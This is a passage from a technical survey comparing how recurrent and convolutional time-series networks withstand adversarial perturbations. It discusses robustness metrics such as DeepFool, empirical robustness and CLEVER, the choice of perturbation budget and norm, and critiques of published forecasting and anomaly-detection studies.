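The convolutional network's lead of 10 to 17 points at the small budget disappears at the large one. The LSTM leads by less than two points at ε = 0.1, and the convolutional network's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed detections, is still 0.6 points higher under FGSM. It is safer to conclude that the curves meet than that the LSTM is more robust to large perturbations. As noted earlier, both networks are also poor examples of their kind.

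### Errors in forecasts

For a forecaster, the curve plots the error E(ε), such as the root-mean-square error, under the worst perturbation found. Papers often reduce the curve to the absolute increase E(ε) − E(0) or the relative increase (E(ε) − E(0))/E(0). These measures can rank models differently when their clean errors differ. In the turbofan study of Mode and Hoque, the clean error was 7.92 for the convolutional network and 5.83 for the LSTM. An attack that added 10 to each error would raise the convolutional network's by 126% and the LSTM's by 172%, so the LSTM would look more fragile by the relative measure despite being more accurate.

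E(ε) is usually more useful to an operator than its ratio to an earlier error, because the size of the error is what affects the operator's decisions. Setting a tolerance makes the comparison clearer still. If an estimate of remaining life is acceptable within 15 cycles, for example, each window has a minimal perturbation that pushes the estimate outside that limit, and the classification curve applies unchanged. A tolerance also prevents a few very bad windows from dominating the result, as they can with root-mean-square error.

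### Minimal perturbation and empirical robustness

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define a classifier's robustness at X as the L2 norm of the minimal perturbation, and its overall robustness as the average of that norm relative to the input's own:

ρ = average of ‖δ_min(X)‖₂ / ‖X‖₂.

For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of w·X + b, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has L2 length |w·X + b|/‖w‖₂. Under the L∞ norm, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weights. DeepFool extends this formula to nonlinear networks. It linearizes the network at the current input, moves the input to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes.

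For a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, DeepFool gave ρ = 0.20, while an estimate from FGSM gave 1.0. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the FGSM estimate used the smallest ε that fooled 90% of the images, but most of the fivefold gap probably comes from FGSM's crude search. DeepFool can also stop at a larger perturbation than necessary, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) presents a family of related attacks that find smaller ones.

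Empirical robustness is a similar score available in a widely used software library. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) defines it as

ER = (1/|I|) Σ ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖Xᵢ‖, summed over the windows i in I,

where I contains only the windows on which the attack succeeded. Leaving out the failures can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten windows each have norm 10. On model P, the attack succeeds on five windows with perturbations of size 1 and fails on the rest, so ER = 0.1. On model Q, it succeeds on the same five with size 1 and on the other five with size 3, so ER = 0.2. Q gets the better score, although P resisted at least as well on every window.

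*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) separates the two quantities that such a score mixes together. Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that the attacker can fool within ε, and adversarial severity is the average minimal perturbation needed to fool the model on those inputs. The paper considers frequency more important in most cases. Empirical robustness is similar to severity, so it should be reported with the attack's success rate.

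Dividing by the norm of the window is a particular problem for sensor data, because some units have an arbitrary zero point. A steady temperature of 20 °C is 293 K, so the same perturbation gives a ratio about 15 times smaller if the data are in kelvin. Subtracting the training mean removes the dependence on the zero point, but windows close to the mean then have tiny norms and inflate the average. Scores can also exceed 1. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* reports 1.11 for a convolutional anomaly detector on a simulated chemical plant, which means that the typical successful perturbation had a larger norm than the window.

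### The CLEVER score

Since attacks overestimate the minimal perturbation, an estimate from below would be a useful complement. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed the CLEVER score for this purpose. Suppose the network's output for its chosen class c exceeds its output for class j by some lead, and that within a distance R of the window this lead changes by at most Lⱼ per unit of perturbation. To make j overtake c, an attacker must then use a perturbation at least as large as the lead divided by Lⱼ, or else go beyond R. The score is the smallest such value over all the other classes:

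CLEVER(X) = minⱼ min{(f_c(X) − fⱼ(X)) / Lⱼ, R}.

With a lead of 3 and an Lⱼ of 20, the attacker needs at least 0.15.

The hard part is finding Lⱼ, the local Lipschitz constant. Weng and colleagues draw batches of random points around the input and calculate the gradient of the lead at each point. They keep the largest gradient norm from each batch, fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima, and use the distribution's upper end as the estimate of Lⱼ. Their experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points, or 512,000 gradients for one input and one rival class, which is a heavy calculation for an LSTM on long windows.

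A true lower bound could never exceed the size of a successful perturbation. When Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the Carlini-Wagner attack in the L2 norm, the score was larger than the successful perturbation for 15% to 25% of images on the image network Inception-v3, depending on the target class, and for at most 4% on two others. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, explains how the estimate can fail badly. If a fragile network first rounds its input to 255 levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER's random points then miss the sudden jumps, and the network gets a high robustness score. Saturated sigmoid units can have the same effect when their gradients round to zero. LSTM gates are sigmoid units, so an LSTM could score higher than a ReLU network for purely numerical reasons.

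The score may also be too far below the attack results to rank two models. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adds a version that uses second derivatives and tests both versions on a seven-layer convolutional network with tanh units. The scores averaged 0.057 and 0.051, while the perturbations that attacks found averaged 0.310. Even if both scores were valid lower bounds, the true minimum could lie anywhere in the sixfold range between the scores and the attack results.

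Different robustness scores for the same model can conflict. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) measured a model that identifies individual devices, before and after adversarial training. Empirical robustness rose from 0.0616 to 0.0648, or about 5%. Loss sensitivity, the average L2 norm of the loss gradient, also rose, from 5.14 to 6.84, which by the toolbox's definition means the model became less smooth and more sensitive. A robustness curve from strong attacks would show directly whether the training had helped, and at which perturbation budgets.

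### What ε = 0.1 means

Two papers can report the same perturbation budget ε but allow changes that differ tenfold in size, because the physical size of ε depends on how the engineer scales the data. A temperature sensor's readings might have a standard deviation of 4 °C and span 40 °C. An ε of 0.1 is then a change of 0.4 °C if the engineer divides the data by the standard deviation, but 4 °C if they rescale the range to run from 0 to 1.

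Some pipelines normalise each window by its own standard deviation, so the same ε corresponds to a different temperature change in each window. For example, ε = 0.1 is 0.4 °C in a window with a standard deviation of 4 °C, but only 0.05 °C in one with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C.

Measured robustness also depends on where the attack enters the pipeline. The CERN pipeline normalises each window and then pads it with zeros to a length of 630, so every real input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 outside the padding. Adding a perturbation after these steps usually produces an array that no sensor readings could have produced. Such an attack appeared to cut the CERN classifier's robust accuracy to 0.095, but the figure was 0.767 when the researchers passed the altered windows through the pipeline and rejected inadmissible ones. They avoid the problem by perturbing the raw signal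 and calculating gradients through the normalisation.

The choice of norm also affects the comparison. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, changing the norm only stretches the robustness curve horizontally. But the amount of stretching differs between models. Suppose one model weights each of 100 readings by 0.1 and another weights a single reading by 1. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1, so the models are equally sensitive under an L2 budget. Their absolute weights add up to 10 and 1, so under an L∞ budget the first model is ten times as sensitive as the second. A model that averages over a long history, whether by recurrence or convolution, will therefore tend to do worse in an L∞ comparison than in an L2 one.

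Window length has a similar effect, because the L2 change that an L∞ budget permits grows as ε√(TN). In the turbofan study, the convolutional network had longer windows than the recurrent networks, so the same ε allowed a 12% larger L2 change. The models need windows of the same length, because fixing the L2 budget instead would allow a smaller change per reading in the longer window.

### Choosing the range

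Sensor noise is a natural reference for the lower end of the range, since an operator cannot distinguish a perturbation of that size from ordinary fluctuation. One standard deviation of noise is too low a figure, because an L∞ budget limits the largest change in the window. The turbofan window has 1,120 readings, and if their errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations. If the temperature sensor above has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, ordinary noise reaches about 0.34 °C somewhere in such a window, which is ε = 0.085 on the standardised scale and 0.0085 on the 0-to-1 scale.

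The CERN researchers based their perturbation budget on the noise in normal beam-loss signals. Radiation from the beam affects both sensors at once, while electronic noise affects each separately, so they allowed a shared perturbation of up to 0.10 and an individual one of up to 0.02, both in units of each channel's standard deviation. Robust accuracy was 0.872 at half this budget, 0.794 at the full budget and 0.392 at twice the budget, so testing only at the full budget would have missed the steep drop at larger perturbations.

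The upper end of the range should stay below the point where the correct label changes. Risse and colleagues estimate this point from the distance between the closest examples of different classes. In a dataset of human activities recorded by smartphone, with 561 features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the smallest distance was 0.26 in the L∞ norm and 1.26 in the L2 norm. They say that any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness from this distance upward, but for the closest pair the conflict begins at half the distance. The point midway between the two examples is 0.13 from each in the L∞ norm, and since a classifier can give it only one label, an attacker with ε = 0.13 can always cause an error on one of the two.

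The smallest distance depends on a single pair, which may include a mislabelled example, so a low percentile of the distances is a steadier guide. Even the percentile is only a rough guide, because a signal can stop belonging to its class long before it matches a recorded example of another. Where experts can judge the altered series, as clinicians did for Han and colleagues' heart signals, their judgement is better evidence. Forecasts have no label to change, so the guide can instead be what a sensor can physically record or what an existing range check would accept.

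Within these limits, it is worth measuring robustness at several small budgets. *ReLATE+* (2025) presents a framework that detects attacks on time-series classifiers and tests it at ε = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. Detection accuracy dropped significantly at 0.01, so the perturbations that do the least damage are also the hardest to detect. Spacing the budgets by factors of about two, for example 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, covers both ends of the range without much extra work.

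### Distances made for time series

L∞ and L2 norms compare two series reading by reading, so a small delay can look like a large change. Take the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which contain the same spike one step apart. Their L∞ distance is 1, as large as if the spike had vanished. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead lets one reading match several readings in the other series, as long as the matches keep their order. It fills in a table of costs,

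C(i, j) = d(xᵢ, zⱼ) + min{C(i−1, j), C(i, j−1), C(i−1, j−1)},

where d(xᵢ, zⱼ) is the difference between reading i of one series and reading j of the other. The last entry, C(T, T), is the DTW distance. For the two spikes it is zero.

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) proves that a DTW limit allows every series that the same limit on the squared L2 distance allows, and more, because matching each reading with its counterpart is one of the alignments that DTW considers. An ideal attacker is therefore at least as strong under the DTW limit. Computing the DTW distance takes time proportional to T², where T is the length of the series, so the paper's attack fixes a random alignment and minimises the distance along it. That distance is never smaller than the true DTW distance, so keeping it within the limit ensures that the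 altered series respects the DTW limit.

The argument for DTW is that ordinary norms allow perturbed series that really belong to another class. Belkhouja and colleagues found that L2 attacks could produce changes larger than the distance between series of different classes, and Belkhouja and Doppa report the same for L∞. This is partly an argument against large budgets, since a small enough ε avoids the problem under any norm. DTW, however, treats a delay as harmless even when timing matters. For example, a model may have to recognise that a peak in forecast power demand is delayed or that a heartbeat comes late.

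Limits on statistical features, which Belkhouja and Doppa use, have this weakness to a greater degree because they ignore order altogether. Smoothness is easier to combine with an ordinary budget, by limiting both the sum of squared steps, Σ(δₜ − δₜ₋₁)², and the largest change. A constant offset then adds nothing to this sum, while a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε adds 4ε² at every step. Such a limit is realistic for a temperature, which cannot jump back and forth every second, but it protects a network that relies on rapid detail much more than one that relies on slow trends. A comparison of architectures should therefore report the plain L∞ curve as well.

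### A fair comparison of two architectures

An experiment can attribute a difference in robustness to recurrence or convolution only if it keeps other things equal. Both models need the same sensors, window, scaling and train-test split. Their clean accuracy should also match as closely as possible, for instance by choosing among several trained versions of each. If their accuracy can't be matched, the experiment can compare the models on the windows that both classify correctly and show the full curves beside that result.

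With 14 sensors, the layer of 64 filters of length 8 described earlier has 7,232 parameters, and an LSTM layer needs about 36 cells to match it. Equal parameter counts don't guarantee equal capacity, so it is better to train each architecture at several sizes and see whether the ranking holds. Dropout and penalties on large weights directly affect a model's sensitivity, so each architecture should get an equally thorough search over these settings, with the choice made on clean validation data. The attacks on both should be equally effective, which may require running one longer than the other, as the previous section explained.

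Retraining the same network from different random weights can change its robustness, so a comparison needs more than one model of each type. Suppose robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With five runs per architecture, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the averages extends about 4.4 points either way, so a gap of 2 points would not be enough to show a difference. ARB4WM does much of what a fair comparison requires. It uses the same training budget, model size and attack settings for all four agents, and averages over 20 evaluation runs. But repeating the evaluation does not show how much retraining the agents would change the result.

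The limited size of the test set also adds uncertainty. The CERN test set has 296 windows, so the robust accuracy of 0.794 measured on it has a 95% interval of roughly 0.75 to 0.84. When two models are tested on the same windows, a paired comparison is more precise. Suppose that, of 300 windows under attack, both models classify 180 correctly, only model A classifies another 30 correctly, and only model B another 15. The robust accuracies are 70% and 65%. Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of −2.5 to 12.5 points, which includes zero. A paired comparison gives 0.7 to 9.3 points, because the windows on which the models agree no longer add noise.

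Both calculations assume that the windows are independent. Windows cut from the same engine or patient are not independent, and overlapping windows share most of their readings. In these cases, the interval should be computed by resampling whole engines or patients, which usually makes it wider.

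## Comparisons on forecasting and remaining-life prediction

In most published comparisons of forecasting models, attacks do more damage to the convolutional network than to the recurrent one, but none of these comparisons meets all the conditions for a fair test. The ranking often depends on how the researchers measure error, how strong the attack is, or how much of the input the attacker controls.

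### Percentages and absolute errors

In 2020, Mode and Hoque made some of the earliest comparisons, testing a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU on household-power, share-price and turbofan data. The household data cover almost four years and seven variables, and the share-price data cover five years. The table shows how much white-box attacks raised the root-mean-square error.

| Data | ε | Attack | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
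|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household power | 0.2 | FGSM | 19.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Household power | 0.2 | BIM | 25.9% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Share price | 0.2 | FGSM | 16.0% | 12.9% | 13.1% |
| Share price | 0.2 | BIM | 35.2% | 27.2% | 28.9% |
| Turbofan engines | 0.3 | FGSM | 231% | 234% | 194% |
| Turbofan engines | 0.3 | BIM | 394% | 451% | 446% |

The convolutional network was the most sensitive model under both attacks, on both household power and share prices. Before any attack, the LSTM was the most accurate on power and the GRU on share prices. The convolutional network's error started higher than theirs and grew by a larger percentage, so it also did worse in absolute terms.

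Some individual forecasts changed by much more than the average. BIM lowered the convolutional network's power forecast from 2.10 kW to 0.37 kW at one hour and raised it from 4.51 kW to 6.94 kW at another.

Part of the gap on household power came from FGSM's weakness. Against the convolutional network, FGSM caused 77% of the increase that BIM caused, but against the LSTM and GRU it caused only 54% and 51%. Switching to BIM therefore narrowed the gap between the convolutional network and the LSTM from 7.6 percentage points to 3.0. On share prices, FGSM caused 45% to 47% of the BIM increase for all three models, and switching widened the gap. BIM's small steps may also have led to an underestimate of the damage to the recurrent networks.

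Model size does not easily explain the convolutional network's greater sensitivity either. The recurrent networks had three layers of 100 units for household power and three layers of 30 for share prices, while the convolutional network had three layers of 60 for both. The convolutional network was more sensitive in both cases, although the LSTM had about 204,000 parameters in the first and only about 19,000 in the second. The data and window length also changed, so this is not a controlled test of size.

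For the turbofan engines, ranking the models by percentage increase in error under BIM gives the opposite order to ranking them by absolute error. The attacked errors below are calculated from the clean errors and percentage increases that Mode and Hoque report.

| Root-mean-square error | CNN | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 7.92 | 5.83 | 5.77 |
| Under FGSM | 26.2 | 19.5 | 17.0 |
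| Under BIM | 39.1 | 32.1 | 31.5 |

The convolutional network had the largest error under attack, and its error rose the most, by 31.2 compared with 26.3 for the LSTM and 25.7 for the GRU. The recurrent networks' errors rose by a larger percentage only because their clean errors were smaller, so the absolute ranking is more useful. In practice the difference hardly matters, because any of the three models would be poor at predicting when an engine needs work with an error above 30.

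The test set was also small, containing the 37 engines with at least 150 cycles of data. If each engine contributed one estimate and the errors were roughly normal, each figure in the table would have a standard error of about 12%. The gap between 39.1 and 32.1 could then be due to chance, although a paired comparison on the same engines might show whether it is.

The attacks also distorted the models' estimates in different ways. Mode and Hoque followed one engine through its life. The attacked convolutional network's estimates of remaining life still fell over time, but they were far from its original estimates. The attacked GRU's estimate stayed almost constant for 104 cycles under FGSM and 129 under BIM before it began to fall. A flat estimate could lead an engineer to believe that the engine is healthy and needs no maintenance. A model with a smaller average error can therefore be more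 misleading when it fails, though one engine is too little evidence that recurrent networks tend to fail this way.

### Unequal budgets and weak attacks

Galib and Bashyal (2023), in *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models*, tested seven models: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a stacked LSTM, a GRU, a convolutional network and two hybrids. Four datasets contain hourly readings of temperature, humidity, wind speed and regional power use, and a fifth contains hurricane wind speeds at six-hour intervals. For each of these five datasets, the models predict the 24th reading from the previous 23. In a sixth task, the models classify whether a person's eyes are open or closed, using a single 117-second EEG recording.

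The next table shows results for three of the models. Each cell gives the result before attack, then under FGSM, BIM and PGD. The EEG row shows accuracy, where higher is better, and the other rows show root-mean-square error.

| Data | LSTM | GRU | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.03 / 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.01 / 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.06 |
| Power use | 0.03 / 0.26 / 0.09 / 0.18 | 0.02 / 0.28 / 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.02 / 0.24 / 0.10 / 0.21 |
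| Humidity | 0.04 / 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 / 0.16 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.14 / 0.14 / 0.12 |
| Wind speed | 0.04 / 0.12 / 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.01 / 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.06 |
| Hurricane intensity | 0.21 / 0.30 / 0.27 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.21 / 0.39 / 0.35 / 0.36 |
| EEG (accuracy) | 0.82 / 0.59 / 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.59 / 0.74 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.74 / 0.65 |

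Galib and Bashyal conclude that the GRU and the simple recurrent network seem more vulnerable than the other models, but their results do not show a difference between the recurrent and convolutional families. Under the most damaging attack in each case, the GRU and the convolutional network have the same error on three of the five forecasting datasets, and the GRU does slightly worse on the other two. The LSTM does better than the convolutional network on humidity and hurricane intensity, but worse on power use and wind speed. On hurricane intensity, the errors of the LSTM and GRU differ by 0.09, while the GRU and the convolutional network have the same error.

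The recurrent networks lost more accuracy than the convolutional network on the EEG recording. The LSTM fell from 82% to 59% and the GRU from 81% to 59%, while the convolutional network fell from 77% to 65%, going from the least accurate of the three to the most accurate. Testing at a single ε can miss this kind of change in ranking.

All these comparisons use unequal attack budgets. Galib and Bashyal used values of ε from 0.1 to 0.3 and step sizes from 0.1 to 0.2, depending on the model and the attack. A model attacked at ε = 0.3 faces three times the perturbation of one attacked at 0.1. On each forecasting dataset, the highest error among these three models under the strongest attack is at most 1.33 times the lowest. Differences in ε alone could easily produce gaps of that size.

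Rounding also makes the percentages unreliable. The GRU's temperature error rose from 0.01 to 0.09, which could be an increase of about 470% to 1,800%. Four of the seven models, including the GRU and the convolutional network, have the same clean and attacked errors on temperature as on wind speed, so the two datasets may not be independent evidence.

The iterated attacks were probably weak. In every forecasting result in the table, FGSM did at least as much damage as BIM and PGD. On power use, FGSM raised the LSTM's error to 0.26, while BIM raised it to only 0.09. A well-tuned iterated attack with the same budget should not do so much worse than FGSM, so BIM had either a smaller budget or poor settings. Galib and Bashyal suggest that BIM may be weak because it starts from the original input, but FGSM starts there too.

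A large step size could explain why FGSM and BIM gave identical errors on some datasets. If α is at least as large as ε, the first step of BIM already uses the whole budget and gives the same perturbation as FGSM. Later steps then change nothing unless a gradient changes sign. Steps that are too small use too little of the budget. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, attacks that used no gradients caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size.

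### How much of the input the attacker controls

The widest gap between a recurrent and a convolutional forecaster is in wind power forecasting. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts*, Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues (2023) attacked an LSTM and a convolutional ResNet with 100 steps of PGD. The perturbation budget was 0.15 on standardised wind speeds, or about 0.5 metres per second. Errors are given as percentages of installed generating capacity.

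| Model | Before attack | Random noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, individual wind farms | 12.90% | 13.01% | 15.30% |
| Convolutional network, all of Germany | 5.24% | 5.22% | 46.18% |

The attack was well tuned, since Heinrich and colleagues chose the number of steps so that doubling it did not increase success. But the two models had different tasks and inputs. The LSTM forecast the power output of one wind farm over the next eight hours. Its inputs were the past 12 hours of power output and one predicted wind speed for each hour ahead. The attacker could change only the wind speeds. The convolutional network forecast the total wind power output for Germany from weather maps with 100 by 85 points, using five hours of maps for each hour it forecast.

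An attacker could therefore change eight numbers in the LSTM's input, but 42,500 in the convolutional network's input for a single hour. At the same ε, the L2 change can reach about 0.42 for the LSTM and 31 for the convolutional network, or 73 times as much. The size of the input also helps explain why even the worst of 100 random perturbations left the convolutional network's error at about 5.2%.

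Even with such a large input, the convolutional network should not have responded so strongly. By a common turbine's power curve, a change of 0.5 metres per second in wind speed should never alter output by more than 10% of its rated power. If that holds at every site, no real change in the weather within the budget could shift national output by more than 10% of capacity. An error of 46% means that the network reacted to patterns with no physical basis.

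The LSTM was more stable, and its responses to attack were more physically plausible. In one example, Heinrich and colleagues tried to make its forecast follow chosen shapes, but the forecast did not match them closely until ε reached 3.0, twenty times the original budget. The altered wind speeds often had a similar shape to the resulting power forecast, as expected of a model that has learned how wind drives turbines. But the experiment cannot show whether an LSTM that read the same weather maps would have been equally stable.

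The turbofan comparison has a milder version of this problem, because the convolutional network's longer windows (100 cycles against 80) allowed a 12% larger L2 change. The convolutional network's error rose by 19% more than the LSTM's under BIM and by 34% more under FGSM. The longer windows could account for much of the BIM difference, but the FGSM difference is harder to explain by window length alone.

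Weather data are a plausible target because forecasters often obtain them from outside services. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) limit the attacker to the few weather readings with the largest gradients at each step. They check whether a plan for restoring electricity after a blackout still works if it relies on the altered demand forecast. Changing a few readings made some stages of the restoration impossible to carry out. The same test would help compare architectures, because two models with equal average errors may differ in how often they cause a plan to fail.

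### Newer forecasting models

*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) compares the two families more evenly. It tests attacks on SegRNN, a recurrent model that reads a series in segments instead of single steps, and TimesNet, a convolutional model that rearranges a series into two-dimensional arrays. Both models read 96 time steps and forecast the next 96. The attacker could change each reading by up to 10% of its value, but had to make the same change in every window that contained the reading.

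The table compares FGSM with the study's own attack, which takes ten steps and combines gradients from all the windows that share a reading. The errors are mean squared errors.

| Data | Model | Error before attack | Increase under FGSM | Increase under the study's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | SegRNN | 0.377 | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| Electricity transformers | TimesNet | 0.446 | 6.2% | 13.8% |
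| Electricity use | SegRNN | 0.206 | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| Electricity use | TimesNet | 0.259 | 6.6% | 24.2% |
| Road traffic | SegRNN | 0.694 | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Road traffic | TimesNet | 0.611 | 3.8% | 15.5% |

Under the stronger attack, the convolutional model was more sensitive on all three datasets. This agrees with the 2020 results on household power and share prices, and this time both models had the same window length, budget and number of steps. Under FGSM, however, the recurrent model was slightly more sensitive on two of the three datasets, so a study using only FGSM would have reached a different conclusion.

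These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Mode and Hoque, because squaring the errors makes a percentage increase larger. The 24.2% increase for TimesNet on electricity use corresponds to about an 11.4% increase in root-mean-square error.

On road traffic, the ranking again depends on the measure. TimesNet lost much more accuracy than SegRNN, but its error under attack was still slightly lower, at 0.705 compared with 0.722. Several weaker attacks reduced SegRNN's error by up to 3.8%, possibly because the perturbations happened to offset a systematic error in its original forecasts.

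Su and colleagues also tested iTransformer, a Transformer-based model. Its error on electricity use rose by 55.6%, more than twice the increase for TimesNet, so the most fragile model on that dataset was neither recurrent nor convolutional. In transfer attacks, perturbations computed on the recurrent SegRNN did more damage to other models than those computed on TimesNet. The advantage Mode and Hoque found for convolutional source models was therefore probably specific to the networks tested.

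Attacks became much stronger when Su and colleagues let them change the same reading differently in each window. On road-traffic data, FGSM then raised TimesNet's error by 86% instead of 4%, and the most damaging attack raised it by 105%. They reported no matching white-box result for SegRNN, so the ranking could change if an attacker can alter each window separately.

PGD raised TimesNet's error by only 60% in that test, probably because its steps were too small. It took ten steps of ε/10 from a random starting point, so a reading that started ε below its original value could at most return to that value. On average, a reading could end only about three-quarters of the permitted distance from its original value in the harmful direction. The steps must total at least 2ε to reach the whole range from any starting point.

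Some recent work examines larger forecasting models pretrained on many kinds of series. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) found that PGD could raise the error of one such model, TimesFM, to as much as 50 times its original level. Another, TimeMoE, resisted PGD but remained vulnerable to black-box attacks. The paper suggests that TimeMoE's gates, which direct each input to different parts of the network, disrupt the gradients PGD relies on.

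That pattern is a typical sign of gradient masking. An LSTM's gates can also cause gradient masking, so a recurrent forecaster that withstands FGSM or BIM needs the same black-box check.

### Robustness curves for recurrent models only

None of these studies plots error against ε for both a recurrent and a convolutional forecaster. Mode and Hoque varied ε only for the most accurate model on each dataset, which was the LSTM for household power and the GRU for share prices and turbofan engines. Su and colleagues varied it only for SegRNN, from 5% to 20% of each reading, and found that the damage grew throughout that range.

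On the turbofan data, increasing ε from 0.3 to 1.2 raised the GRU's error from 17.0 to 32.63 under FGSM and from 31.5 to 53.67 under BIM. If both tests used the same 37 engines, this fourfold increase in ε multiplied the error added by the attack by only 2.4 under FGSM and 1.9 under BIM, so results at one ε cannot be scaled proportionally to another.

A convolutional network might follow a different curve because it lacks the cap on forecast error that a bounded hidden state can provide. Its disadvantage in absolute error might therefore grow at larger budgets, but confirming this would require testing both models over a range of budgets.

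Su and colleagues also varied SegRNN's window length from 48 to 120 steps and found lower errors under attack with longer windows. The error under attack includes the model's clean error, which may have fallen as the model received more history, so this result does not necessarily contradict the idea that a longer window gives the attacker more inputs to change. Separating the two effects would require the clean error at each window length.

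The turbofan data would be a good place to measure the missing curves. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) describes C-MAPSS as the default public benchmark for predicting turbofan life, and trains a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer on its official data split. It tests whether explanations of the models' predictions stay stable under sensor noise, but not whether the predictions withstand an attack. A study could test whether the 2020 ranking holds by attacking such models at several budgets, with windows of equal length and several training runs for each architecture.

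## Comparisons on classification and anomaly detection

Forecasting studies mostly found the convolutional network easier to mislead, but results for classification and anomaly detection are mixed. On data from a simulated chemical plant and on network traffic, the LSTM appeared less robust, at least to small perturbations. On three benchmark sets of single-variable series, the strongest attacks fooled the convolutional network more often. None of these results isolates the effect of recurrence, because the models also differed in size and training, or the attacks did not work equally well on both.

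### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

*A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez et al., 2022) compared a 1D-CNN with an LSTM on the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. The simulation records 41 measurements and 11 control settings every three minutes. Each input window held five time steps of all 52 variables, or 260 numbers, in units of each variable's standard deviation. The networks labelled each window as normal or as one of 17 kinds of anomaly.

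To make anomalies pass as normal, the attack used a version of BIM that moved each reading by 0.005 per step towards the normal class. It stopped once the network classified the window as normal, or after 100 steps. It did not use clipping, but the step limit kept the change to any reading within 0.5.

A perturbation can also remove the anomaly itself. Perales Gómez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who closes the valves of a water supply. Altering the valve settings may hide the attack from the detector, but if the altered settings reopen the valves, the attack no longer does any harm. To find such cases, the researchers trained two "support models", a random forest and an XGBoost model, which both combine many decision trees. They discarded any altered window that both support models also classified as normal. For the remaining windows, they calculated empirical robustness,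 the size of the perturbation divided by the size of the original window.

| | 1D-CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 12,597 | 2,453 |
| Dropout in training | Yes | No |
| F1 score before attack | 0.976 | 0.929 |
| Windows changed to "normal", out of 4,000,000 | 3,007,479 (75%) | 2,652,192 (66%) |
| Discarded by the support models | 462,023 | 270,110 |
| Kept | 2,545,456 (64%) | 2,382,082 (60%) |
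| Median empirical robustness | 1.110 | 0.601 |
| Median CLEVER score | 0.046 | 0.023 |

Perales Gómez and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network is much more robust, based on a median score almost twice the LSTM's. They attribute the difference mostly to the convolutional network's larger size and to dropout, which only it used, rather than to convolution. Dropout switches off random units during training and tends to make the decision boundary smoother. The LSTM had only 2,453 parameters, enough for about nine cells with 52 inputs.

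The short window also limits the comparison. A filter of length five would cover the whole window, and the LSTM had to remember only four earlier steps, so differences due to long memory could hardly appear.

### What empirical robustness leaves out

The attack succeeded on 75% of windows against the convolutional network and 66% against the LSTM. Empirical robustness does not reflect this difference because it leaves out failed attacks. After the support models removed some windows, the gap shrank to four percentage points, with the attack still succeeding less often against the LSTM.

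The two measures conflict because they describe different parts of the robustness curve. For each model, half of the kept windows lie below the median. About 32% of all attacked windows therefore fooled the convolutional network with a relative perturbation below 1.110, and about 30% fooled the LSTM with one below 0.601, which is about half as large. By the end of the attack, however, more windows had fooled the convolutional network. The curves probably cross, with the LSTM weaker against small changes and the convolutional network weaker against the full attack.

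Even this reading depends on the size of the original windows. If the norms are L2 norms, the largest possible perturbation is 0.5 × √260, or about 8.1, so only a window with a norm below 7.3 can give a ratio of 1.110. Standardisation gives the training windows a root-mean-square norm of √260, or about 16. At least half of the kept windows for the convolutional network must therefore have been unusually close to the training mean. The network's high score may mean that fooling it required larger perturbations, that the attack succeeded on windows with smaller norms, or both.

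The filtering adds uncertainty because the support models, with F1 scores of only 0.781 and 0.844, misclassified many windows before any attack. They can also classify an altered window as normal when it is still anomalous, because perturbations transfer between models. Perales Gómez and colleagues chose tree-based models partly to make this less likely. Counting the unaltered anomalies that both support models already classify as normal would be a useful control.

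They also report that both networks would appear about twice as robust without the filtering. That is a surprisingly large change for a median, because removing even the largest 15% of the values would move the median only to what had been the 42nd percentile.

The CLEVER scores agree with the ranking by empirical robustness. Saturated gates can inflate an LSTM's CLEVER score, as described earlier, but here the LSTM scored lower, so inflation cannot explain the result. The scores are too small to check against the attack, because if no gradient is zero, one attack step changes the window by 0.005 × √260, or about 0.08 in L2, which is more than either score.

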